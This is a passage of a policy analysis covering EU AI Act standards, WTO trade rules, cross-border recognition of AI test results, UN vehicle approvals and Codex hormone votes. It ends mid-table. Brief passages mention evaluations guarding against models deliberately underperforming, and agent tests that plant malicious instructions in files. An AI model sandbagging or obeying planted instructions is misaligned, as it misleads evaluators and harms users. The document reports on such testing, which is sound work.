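The AI Act describes in general terms what a high-risk system must achieve. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail.

The Commission begins by sending a request to the European standards organisations. It sent one to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and replaced it in June 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects covered by the request: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. JTC 21, a joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join the committee through their national standards bodies, and anyone can comment on a draft during a public enquiry.

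European Commission officials attend the meetings but do not vote or draft. They explain the law to the drafters and point out defects early. Seven had registered as observers when the Commission answered an inquiry that the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had opened in September 2025. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

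The Commission assesses each finished standard against a checklist. The standard must agree with the law without reinterpreting it, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain reproducible tests. Its requirements should preferably apply to the product rather than the company, although some of the Act's own duties, such as quality management under Article 17, apply to the company.

If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has the presumption of conformity, and an authority that doubts the product has to show that it doesn't comply. An annex matches the standard's clauses to articles of the Act, and the presumption covers only those articles. A company that follows the cited standard on quality management therefore still has to show by other means that its hiring tool is accurate. The European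 Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

If the standards organisations deliver no standards or inadequate ones, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, which also give a presumption of conformity. These bind providers more tightly than harmonised standards do, because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was worried about delays but had no plans to use this power. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. The Commission has no vote in the committee drafting the standards, but the possibility that it could use this power still gives it some influence there.

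### Risk to the company and risk to the applicant

The Commission says that European standards should preferably rely on international ones, but it objects to ISO/IEC 42001, starting with its definition of "risk". ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, whether good or bad, and ISO/IEC 23894 adds that the effect is on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

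The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same software. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 8% of suitable men and 12% of suitable women, and 2,500 suitable women apply. The tool rejects 300 of them, 100 more than it would at the men's rate. The employer still has plenty of good candidates and the vendor keeps its customer. If a lawsuit seems unlikely, the effect on either company's objectives is small, even though the 100 women have already been harmed.

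*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, bases much of its argument on this difference. It finds that international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while standards for the Act must prioritise the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. It also says that standards for the Act should cover the product from design to use, rather than concentrate on how the organisation runs itself. The Commission reached the same conclusion about ISO/IEC 42001 in its reply to the Ombudsman. It said the standard could not satisfy Article 17 because the two texts understand "risk" differently and their management systems have different aims.

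Another problem with ISO/IEC 23894 is that it contains only guidance and recommendations. According to the JRC, such a document cannot create a presumption of conformity, because an authority could not tell whether a company had complied with it.

In 2024 JTC 21 declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and the IEC, citing the "specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). Joint development would have given China and the United States a say in documents that define compliance with a European law. It might also have produced a single text for all markets.

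### Would the refusal survive a trade dispute?

If China complained at the WTO that the EU should have based Article 17 on ISO/IEC 42001, the result would bind both governments because they belong to the interim appeal arrangement. China would first have to establish that the TBT Agreement applies, which is uncertain for software and even more uncertain for a duty about how a company is managed. The argument here assumes that it does apply, using the AI in a hospital scanner as the example.

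The EU could hardly claim to have used ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis after rejecting it in writing as unsuitable. It would rely on the exception for standards that are "ineffective or inappropriate", and under the sardines ruling China would have to prove that the standard was effective and appropriate.

The EU's best argument is that ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company decide which risks it will accept. A company could tolerate the hiring tool's treatment of women, record the decision properly and pass its audit. A standard that permits this cannot reliably achieve the Act's purpose. The dispute over American meat labels is a useful precedent, because there too the international standard addressed a different question from the regulator's. The EU could add that Article 17 includes duties, such as reporting serious incidents to the authorities, that only make sense within its own law.

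China could reply that ISO/IEC 42001 does consider people. The standard requires an organisation to assess the consequences of its AI systems for individuals, groups and society, and to take the results into account in its risk assessment. The Commission plays this down when it contrasts company and citizen. China could also point out that Article 2.4 obliges governments to use the "relevant parts" of a standard, so a flaw in one clause does not excuse ignoring the rest. The EU's own researchers at JRC found that some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 were relevant and that new European standards could refer to them. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023), an earlier JRC study, found that the international standards then under consideration already partly covered the Act's requirements. China could therefore argue that the EU should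 have started from the international text, replaced its definition of risk and added what was missing.

The EU would probably win on quality management, because a requirement to consider consequences for people only obliges a company to study them, and the company can still accept a harm it has studied. The argument about relevant parts is harder to answer. The EU's position would be stronger if it could show that the European standard had kept the clauses the EU's researchers thought reusable.

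The EU's objection to guidance documents would be weaker, because the TBT Agreement counts "guidelines" as standards and a regulator can turn a recommendation into a requirement by changing "should" to "shall". The EU cannot cite ISO/IEC 23894 as it stands because it needs verifiable requirements, but that need does not prevent it from using the standard as a starting point.

A difference in who bears the risk would also be a poor reason for a new European method of measuring accuracy. Counting the tumours that a scanner misses takes the same arithmetic whether the hospital or the patient bears the risk. If JTC 21 wrote formulas that contradicted ISO/IEC TS 4213, the EU would need a technical reason.

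### What Europe has adopted

The European choices so far roughly follow this line. JTC 21 has adopted SC 42's texts on vocabulary, machine learning frameworks, software quality and bias, according to the list in ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). It has also adopted ISO/IEC 23894 as a European standard, though this has no legal effect under the Act. JRC expected a smaller group of documents developed in Europe to contain most of the requirements that apply across sectors, and to refer to the others where useful.

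The first AI Act standard developed in Europe is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. It covers how a provider of AI systems in any sector should set up, run and maintain its quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision 2026/2274. Providers that follow it are presumed to conform with Article 17, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

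ISO/IEC 5259-4, the data quality standard whose development China led, has a weaker status. China announced the standard's European adoption as new in November 2026, but CEN had approved the text on 18 May 2025, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2025). Members of CEN and CENELEC must adopt every European standard unaltered as a national standard, so the 30-odd countries in the Chinese announcement did not each examine the text and choose it for assessing AI.

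By late October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only standard the Commission had cited for the AI Act. A company that manages its training data by the Chinese-led standard can use its records as evidence, but it has to persuade an authority that they satisfy Article 10, which covers data. The JRC doubted that the ISO/IEC work available in 2024 would be enough to meet that requirement. It wanted data measures tied to the specific risks a provider had found in its system, such as a shortage of women in a hiring tool's training data.

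| Document | Written by | Position in Europe | Presumption under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management | SC 42 | Commission ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894, risk management guidance | SC 42 | European standard since 2024 | No |
| ISO/IEC 5259-4, data quality process | SC 42, in a project led by China | European standard since 2025 | No |
| EN 18286, quality management | JTC 21 | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 | Yes, for Article 17 |

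In the TBT Committee, the EU can cite these adoptions as proof that it uses international standards. They help foreign developers less than those developers might expect, because the document that counts for Article 17 is European. A Korean company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could reuse much of its paperwork for EN 18286, but it would have to fill the gaps and pay for any extra audit.

### Fixed dates for unfinished standards

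CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025, according to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The JRC had warned in 2024 that agreeing even on the scope of the new standards was often difficult. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, when no company could yet have relied on a cited standard.

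In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until the necessary standards and other support were in place, according to ETUC. The plan included final dates after which the rules would apply even without the standards. The delay would have given companies on the committee drafting the standards a reason to work slowly.

The legislators chose fixed dates. Their amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026, and the preamble lists the delay in standards as a reason for the change. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment software, credit scoring and some police uses. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and toys. A system on the market before the relevant date falls under the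 rules only if its design later changes significantly. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

The schedule is tight. WITNESS, which has taken part in JTC 21 through the British standards body since March 2026, reports that the remaining standards should appear by early 2027. The Commission took three months to cite EN 18286. If the others came out in March 2027 and were cited as quickly, the vendor of a hiring tool would have about six months to apply several standards at once.

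Providers can comply without harmonised standards, and a large firm's lawyers could assemble the evidence for each article. Small firms would find this harder and may turn to an ISO/IEC certificate because it is the only one they can buy. The delay in European standards therefore helps international standards in the market, even though the Commission has ruled against one of them.

JRC expects cited standards to give providers criteria for choosing and justifying their own measures and thresholds, not to prescribe an accuracy threshold for every high-risk system. The vendor of the hiring tool may have to explain why an 8% error rate is acceptable, but it will probably not find a permitted rate in any European document.

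### A code in place of standards

The Commission's request for standards leaves out the duties on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No international body had finished such a protocol for language models when the duty took effect.

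A code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, fills the gap. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies, academics and civil society groups. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it adequately covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code by August 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

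That chapter contains the code's rules on evaluation. Developers must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Their tests must bring out what the model can do, which may mean giving it tools, more computing time or extra training, and must guard against the model deliberately performing badly. Developers must also check whether the safeguards work. Outside evaluators must normally take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

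The code covers the dangerous abilities that the Network's guide mostly leaves out, but it is less precise about method. A laboratory could not run a test from it as it could from a benchmark. Each company defines the levels of risk it will measure, decides which are acceptable and explains its reasons to the Commission. The Commission objected to ISO/IEC 42001 partly because of the standard's aims and its idea of risk. Like that standard, the code lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable, but it fixes the main dangers in advance, all of them dangers to the public, and a regulator reads the companies' reasons.

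Following the code is a way of demonstrating compliance, but it does not give a presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards and common specifications can provide. The Commission can still conclude that a signatory broke the law. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for standards on general-purpose models because it was waiting to see how the code worked, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. The delay is a disadvantage for trade because without a request there is no formal European project for other countries' experts to compare with SC 42's. A code that only EU bodies have approved also has no claim to be an international standard. But the caution is reasonable, since a standard written in 2024 would by now describe tests that current models pass easily.

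### Who may read the law

The members of CEN, CENELEC and ISO sell their standards. Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect commercial interests, and a lower EU court agreed with it. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the sale of standards was not a reason to withhold harmonised standards from the public.

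On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice overturned the refusal to disclose the harmonised standards. It had held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. People must be able to read the law, so the court found an overriding public interest in disclosure.

The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it accepted that it must disclose standards once it has cited them, because they have legal effects only from then on. It said that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions can stay confidential because releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Under this reading, EN 18286 has been open to disclosure since its citation in October 2026, but drafts on the other subjects remain closed, although companies would like to prepare for those standards.

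The ruling led to a dispute with ISO and the IEC, because many European standards reproduce their texts word for word. If the Commission cites such a standard, the public can demand an ISO document that ISO's members sell. In late 2024 the two organisations took the Commission to the EU's General Court over access to such standards. Both sides now have a reason to keep international texts out of the Official Journal, since ISO and the IEC could lose sales whenever the EU gives one of their standards legal force, and the Commission could face a copyright claim. Citing ISO/IEC 5259-4 for the AI Act would carry these risks, whatever the standard's merits. Keeping international standards out for this reason would be an odd outcome for trade policy, since the TBT Agreement encourages governments to put them into their laws. The ruling's reasoning on open access is still hard to fault.

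It is harder to find out who wrote the standards than to read them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that large technology firms dominated JTC 21 and that the public could not find out whom its experts worked for. The Commission replied that it could not find out their employers either. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent.

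WITNESS reports that companies dominate JTC 21, but the Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire within the committee in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both could be accurate, because an independent consultant may have corporate clients, and the people who answered the questionnaire may not be the ones who attend every meeting. Other signs of balance are that an organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and that the EU pays consumer, environmental and trade union groups to take part.

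On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The EU's 2003 guidelines for cooperation with its standards organisations repeat the WTO's principles of openness and transparency. The WTO's principles also call for impartiality, which outsiders cannot check while the experts' employers are secret.

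## Recognising test results across borders

A shared standard saves exporters little if every country repeats the test. Trade rules encourage governments to accept foreign test results, but each government decides whether to trust them. That trust usually depends on a series of institutions that check one another's work. For AI, the bodies that check auditors are largely in place, but the measurements are not yet stable. When three government institutes tested the same model in 2024, their scores on one test differed by more than nine points.

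### How a foreign test report earns trust

American law requires an outside laboratory to test the paint on a children's toy for lead, and the laboratory may be in Vietnam or China. The American regulator accepts the report because of several safeguards:

1. *A test method.* The regulator specifies how to prepare the paint and measure the lead.
2. *Reference measurements.* Laboratories can buy samples whose lead content a measurement institute has already established. A laboratory that gets the wrong figure for such a sample knows that its equipment or procedure is faulty.
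3. *A competent laboratory.* ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to validate its methods, estimate the uncertainty of its results and compare them with those of other laboratories.
4. *Accreditation.* An authorised body inspects the laboratory and confirms that it meets ISO/IEC 17025 for particular tests. Accreditation for lead says nothing about flammability.
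5. *Mutual recognition.* Accreditation bodies evaluate one another and treat each other's decisions as equivalent. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) set up the main arrangement for laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) set up one for certifiers.
6. *The regulator's acceptance.* The American regulator has chosen to rely on laboratories accredited under the ILAC arrangement. Nothing in that arrangement forces a government to do so.

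The bodies that issue certificates must also be competent. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for those that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. These audits do not measure the software, so they can work without reference measurements. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore the easiest AI certificate to recognise abroad, but it gives a foreign regulator the least information about a particular product.

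Standards for assessing AI products are less advanced. The draft ISO/IEC 42007 (ISO/IEC, 2026) offers guidance on designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems, and its public enquiry in Germany closed only on 3 November. Any such scheme also needs requirements that an assessor can check. ISO/IEC 17007 (ISO, 2025), which took effect in 2026, explains how to write standards and regulations that contain such requirements.

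### Articles 6 and 9

Article 6.1 of the WTO's TBT Agreement requires governments to accept the results of foreign testing and certification "whenever possible", even if the foreign procedures differ from their own. The duty applies only if the importing government is "satisfied" that those procedures give an assurance equivalent to its own. It may first consult the exporting country about the competence of its laboratories, and it may limit acceptance to bodies that the exporting country has designated. Even after accepting a result, it can carry out reasonable spot checks.

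Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government must take accreditation into account as an indication of competence. ILAC's *The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* presents this as recognition of ILAC's own arrangement. This overstates the Agreement, which mentions accreditation only as an example and never names ILAC. A government that considers an accredited laboratory's report and still has good reason to doubt it can ask for another test.

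The rest of Article 6 only encourages governments to negotiate mutual recognition agreements and to let foreign laboratories take part in their testing schemes on equal terms. Some trade agreements require this equal treatment. British government guidance, *National Treatment of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2025), explains one such clause in the trans-Pacific trade agreement CPTPP. The clause aims to spare businesses duplicate assessments. It lets a Japanese laboratory seek approval to test for the British market on the same terms as a British one, though the laboratory would still have to test against British rules.

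Under Article 9, governments must create and join international systems for conformity assessment "wherever practicable". An arrangement among the Network's ten members to accept one another's AI test results would not qualify, because an international system must be open to all WTO members. Article 10.7 would require the ten to notify other WTO members of the arrangement if it could significantly affect trade, and encourages them to discuss similar terms with any country that asks. China or Brazil could therefore request talks but could not insist on joining.

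In March 2024, the TBT Committee issued voluntary guidelines to help regulators choose conformity assessment procedures that verify compliance without creating needless obstacles to trade. According to ILAC's *New TBT Committee Guidelines on Conformity Assessment*, they describe the value of accreditation and how the ILAC and IAF arrangements can support acceptance of results worldwide. In March 2026, the Committee held a session on mutual recognition across sectors, announced in ANSI's *WTO TBT Committee to Host Thematic Sessions on Conformity Assessment* (2026).

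All these provisions cover goods, so they would help the maker of a hospital scanner more than the provider of an online chatbot. They also assume that a competent foreign laboratory would get roughly the same result as a domestic one. For AI, the best evidence of this comes from three exercises in which the Network's members tested models together.

### One model in three laboratories

The pilot took place in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and their experts met weekly. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the results.

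One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same examples. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while the final American score was 96.4% and the final British score was 94.8%. The institutes exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that their software extracted answers from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

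The gap on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text, instead arose because the institutes had chosen to prompt the model differently.

| Institute | Examples shown | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

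If a country set a pass mark of 80, the model would pass on the American report and fail on the other two, although no laboratory had made a mistake. The American institute had worked harder to bring out what the model could do. The margins of error, all under half a point, did not reflect this difference because they excluded the effect of changing the prompt. A chemist comparing lead results would want the uncertainty to also cover differences in method between laboratories.

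The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record such choices but doesn't prescribe them. Recording them makes a result easier to interpret but doesn't make two results equivalent. An international standard for use in regulation would have to fix the prompts or specify how much effort to spend on improving them.

The pilot also suggests a substitute for the reference paint sample: a fixed version of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. A laboratory could first show that it gets the agreed score on that model and then test the product. This check would have caught Singapore's software problem. It would work less well for a skill that the reference model lacks, and developers could eventually tune their own models to the same benchmark.

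### Languages and automated graders

The Network's next exercise tested whether safeguards work in different languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that Singapore ran two open-weight models in ten languages, from English and French to Kiswahili and Telugu. The participating institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. A third model graded the answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and people at the institutes then judged them too.

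The models were usually slightly safer in English, and results in the other languages stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. The larger problem for recognition was the grading. The automated grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. Graders often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

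A Japanese regulator therefore could not treat a report based on this grader as equivalent to one based on human judgement, even if it trusted the laboratory. Human judgement is also an imperfect reference, because most languages had few reviewers and some reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

The right response to a test prompt can also depend on national law. The Canadian team, which assessed the Cantonese results, noted that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested respect for copyright in Canada, where protection ended in 2016. Helping with the request would break the law in some countries but not in others. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally. This would make a test fairer in each country but its results harder to compare between countries.

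### Agents

The most recent of the three exercises, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested agents in two separate parts. In the part that Singapore led, two agents used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud, while others hid a malicious instruction in a file that it had to read. People judged that one agent had behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average and the other in about 23%.

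The automated graders did worse on these tasks than on conversations. One disagreed with people on 15 to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. They were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin, so a laboratory could not correct the scores by subtracting the same amount from each.

In the other part, which Britain led, the British, European and Australian teams tested two models on hacking challenges. They ran each challenge ten times and varied one setting at a time. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference to its success rate. Doubling the limit on the amount of text it could process also made almost no difference. These results are encouraging for recognition because they suggest that some differences between laboratories may not matter.

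The number of attempts did matter. On a set of 79 challenges, one model solved 45 (57%) on some attempts but not on others, and the other did so on 39 (49%). A laboratory that tried each challenge only once could therefore get a noticeably different list of successes if it repeated the test. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Some failures came from faults in the tests rather than from the models. One challenge gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. A second laboratory using the same faulty environment would repeat the wrong result, so agreement between laboratories does not prove that a score is right.

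The write-up itself shows the need for checking. Seah and colleagues link the harm from a higher "temperature", a setting that makes a model's choices more random, to Model E in their analysis but to Model F in their summary.

### Results that others cannot check

An importing country can more easily recognise a test result if it can repeat the test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to report the model's version and settings, the questions, the grading method, any conflicts of interest, and the margin of error as a confidence interval.

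ISED also recommends keeping some tests secret, both to prevent misuse and to keep models from being trained on the questions, and sharing more with trusted governments than with the public. Such trust is likely to follow political alliances. The Network's members could inspect each other's secret tests, while a regulator in China or Brazil might receive only the score and a description. That regulator could reasonably say it was not "satisfied" under Article 6.1.

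Recognition is also difficult for applications built on models. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) explains that their test results depend on the user, the purpose and the connected data, which makes the results hard to compare across deployments. An airline's chatbot that passed a test with British refund rules might invent a policy once connected to the airline's Australian rules. The institute sees no universal pass mark and suggests comparing a system with its earlier versions, with similar systems or with people doing the same job. However, a foreign regulator would learn little from a comparison with a system it does not know.

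Many countries may have to accept other countries' test results without being able to offer their own. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined the roles of all ten Network members in the joint exercises in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from grading answers to writing test tasks about fraud and phishing, but the published reports record no case of Kenya running a model.

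In the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, teams that designed a test but depended on others for computers, funding and access to models never gained more than partial independence. Accreditation would not solve this, because a laboratory has to run a test itself before anyone can accredit it. Article 12.5 of the TBT Agreement asks governments to take reasonable measures to help developing countries participate in international assessment systems. For AI, that help would have to include computing power and access to models as well as seats at meetings.

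### What companies can buy in 2026

Commercial certifiers are launching AI schemes before these problems are solved. BSI, which is Britain's national standards body and also sells certification, launched three on 14 October 2026, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

The scheme for language-model applications tests a finished product, such as a customer-service chatbot with its own data and safeguards. BSI can measure whether the product's answers are correct, relevant, consistent with their sources and free of toxic language. The customer receives the results with a list of strengths and areas for improvement. BSI's page for the service, *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, advertises accreditation from American, Dutch and British bodies, but that accreditation covers BSI's audits of companies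 under ISO/IEC 42001, not these tests.

BSI's risk management scheme leads to a certificate that refers to ISO/IEC 23894 and the American NIST framework. Both documents are voluntary guidance, so its assessors must judge for themselves what is enough for certification, and another certifier might judge differently. The certificate may reassure a buyer, but it does not replace any assessment a regulator requires.

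The third scheme covers biometric systems, such as software that identifies people in a crowd or infers their emotions. The EU AI Act requires an outside assessment for some of these systems. BSI follows the Act's procedure, which includes reviewing the technical documentation and, where necessary, the model and its data. The service is a pilot until a public authority designates BSI as a "notified body", the EU's term for an officially approved assessor. For now, BSI can help a company prepare but cannot give it legal approval.

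BSI's German competitor DEKRA is further along with accreditation. In March the Dutch accreditation council accredited it to assess the same categories of biometric systems, though DEKRA had not announced designation under the AI Act either. SGS and the TÜV companies sell tests, reviews and preparation services.

Article 39 of the AI Act lets the EU authorise assessors in countries with which it has an agreement, if they meet the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. An accredited Korean laboratory could then assess a Korean biometric system for the European market. Without such an agreement, a foreign company usually needs an assessor established in the EU.

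Good certificates would not remove the need to show that a test predicts anything useful. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) cites an international expert report's finding that current evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance. Countries could therefore agree on a chatbot's score and still be wrong about how it will treat customers.

### Cars approved once for many countries

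For cars, a treaty instead requires countries to recognise each other's approvals. Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, governments adopt common regulations for vehicles and their parts. A manufacturer submits a model of car or headlamp to the approval authority in one participating country, which has an approved testing service test it. Every other country that applies the same regulation must then accept the approval without further tests.

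The agreement contains several safeguards against lax approval authorities. Testing services must show their competence, with ISO/IEC 17025 as one of the reference standards. The authority must check that the factory keeps making the product as approved. A country that finds a non-compliant product can stop its sale until the approving authority has dealt with the problem. Countries also choose which regulations to apply, so joining the agreement does not oblige them to accept every kind of approval.

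The agreement already covers a form of automated driving. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It originally limited them to 60 km/h but has allowed up to 130 km/h since 2023. The driver may stop steering but must be ready to take over. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must stop as safely as it can. The car must also record when the system was in control.

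Regulation No. 157 contains pass marks as well as procedures. In its original version, the car generally had to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cut into its lane if the time left before a collision was more than *v*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second. The 6 is a firm braking rate in metres per second squared, and the 0.35 allows for a delay before the brakes take full effect. At a difference of 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of nearly 12 metres. Test tracks in Japan and Germany can both check whether a car meets this limit.

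A test track cannot reproduce every traffic situation, so the authority also audits how the manufacturer identified hazards and made the system safe. Companion regulations require manufacturers to manage cybersecurity and software updates throughout a vehicle's life. If an update affects an approved function, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. This addresses the problem of certificates that no longer match the software, which AI regulators also face.

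In December 2021 Germany granted Mercedes-Benz the first approval under the regulation. Other countries that apply the regulation must accept the system as safe to sell, but their traffic laws still determine whether drivers may take their hands off the wheel. The United States, Canada and China are outside the agreement. American manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, which is partly why the US government seeks promises like Indonesia's to accept American vehicles.

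The approach would be hard to copy for a general chatbot. Lane-keeping is a narrow task, collisions are easy to recognise, and the participating governments broadly agree on which ones a careful driver would avoid. Those governments also had more than sixty years' experience of accepting one another's approvals. Software that looks for tumours would be easier to handle this way, since doctors can often establish later whether a tumour was there, but governments would still have to agree on how many tumours it may miss.

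Automated driving without a human ready to take over is a harder test of the treaty. The UN forum that writes the regulations planned to complete rules for it by mid-2026. Its preparatory work combines audits of the manufacturer, simulation, track and road tests, and monitoring after sale. Countries would then be recognising another authority's judgement of a manufacturer's safety argument, which is harder to check than a gap of 12 metres.

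## What recognition would do to AI safety rules

If governments and trade judges treated an AI standard as the international reference, national rules that followed it would be easier to defend and stricter rules easier to challenge. Food safety is the best evidence for this, because trade law gave the Codex Alimentarius Commission's standards that role in 1995. Governments could still set stricter rules, but they had more reason to contest Codex standards, and the Commission adopted two of the most disputed by margins of four and two votes. AI standards would face a further problem that beef standards did not, because AI tests can go out of date before a committee finishes a draft.

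### Votes on beef hormones

Some farmers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. In the late 1980s the European Community banned the practice, along with imports of meat from treated animals. The United States regarded the ban as protection for European farmers, who were producing too much beef.

In July 1991 the Codex Alimentarius Commission voted 27 to 12, with nine abstentions, to reject residue limits for four of these hormones. Such limits set the largest amount of a drug that may remain in meat. The Commission's scientific advisers had found all four hormones safe under specified conditions. The Dutch delegation, speaking for the Community's members, did not dispute the scientific evaluation but objected in principle to limits for a practice that those members banned. Carol Kramer, an official at the US Department of Agriculture, wrote in Resources' *Implications of the Hormone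 Controversy for International Food Safety Standards* that the vote legitimised a "fourth criterion", the need for a new technology, alongside its safety, efficacy and quality.

Finland, Norway and Sweden did not allow growth hormones at home either, yet they voted for the limits. The vote had little effect on them, because each government could decide at the time whether to accept a Codex standard. In *Changing the Codex* (2002), Veggeland and Borgen describe the Codex of those years as a "gentlemen's club", where a country would let a standard pass even if it had no intention of following it.

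From January 1995 the WTO's food safety agreement made Codex standards the reference for all WTO members, including those that had voted against them. Later that year the Codex Alimentarius Commission again considered limits for the hormones, which now numbered five. Spain, on behalf of the EU's members, asked for a postponement and lost by 31 votes to 28. At the request of the United States, the delegates then voted by secret ballot and adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The European Community's observer complained that the secrecy cast doubt on the value of Codex's work.

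Norway and Switzerland had supported the limits in 1991, but in 1995 they voted to postpone. So did Finland and Sweden, which had joined the EU in the meantime. Six countries that had opposed the limits in 1991, including China and Indonesia, voted against postponing. The comparison is imperfect, because a country could want more time and still favour the limits, and nobody knows how each one voted in the secret ballot. Delegates were also already thinking about trade in 1991, when negotiators were planning to give Codex its new role. But it is hard to imagine the Nordic countries supporting the limits once a Codex limit could be used against countries that had allowed its adoption.

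| Year | Drug | For | Against | Abstentions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Four growth hormones | 12 | 27 | 9 | Rejected |
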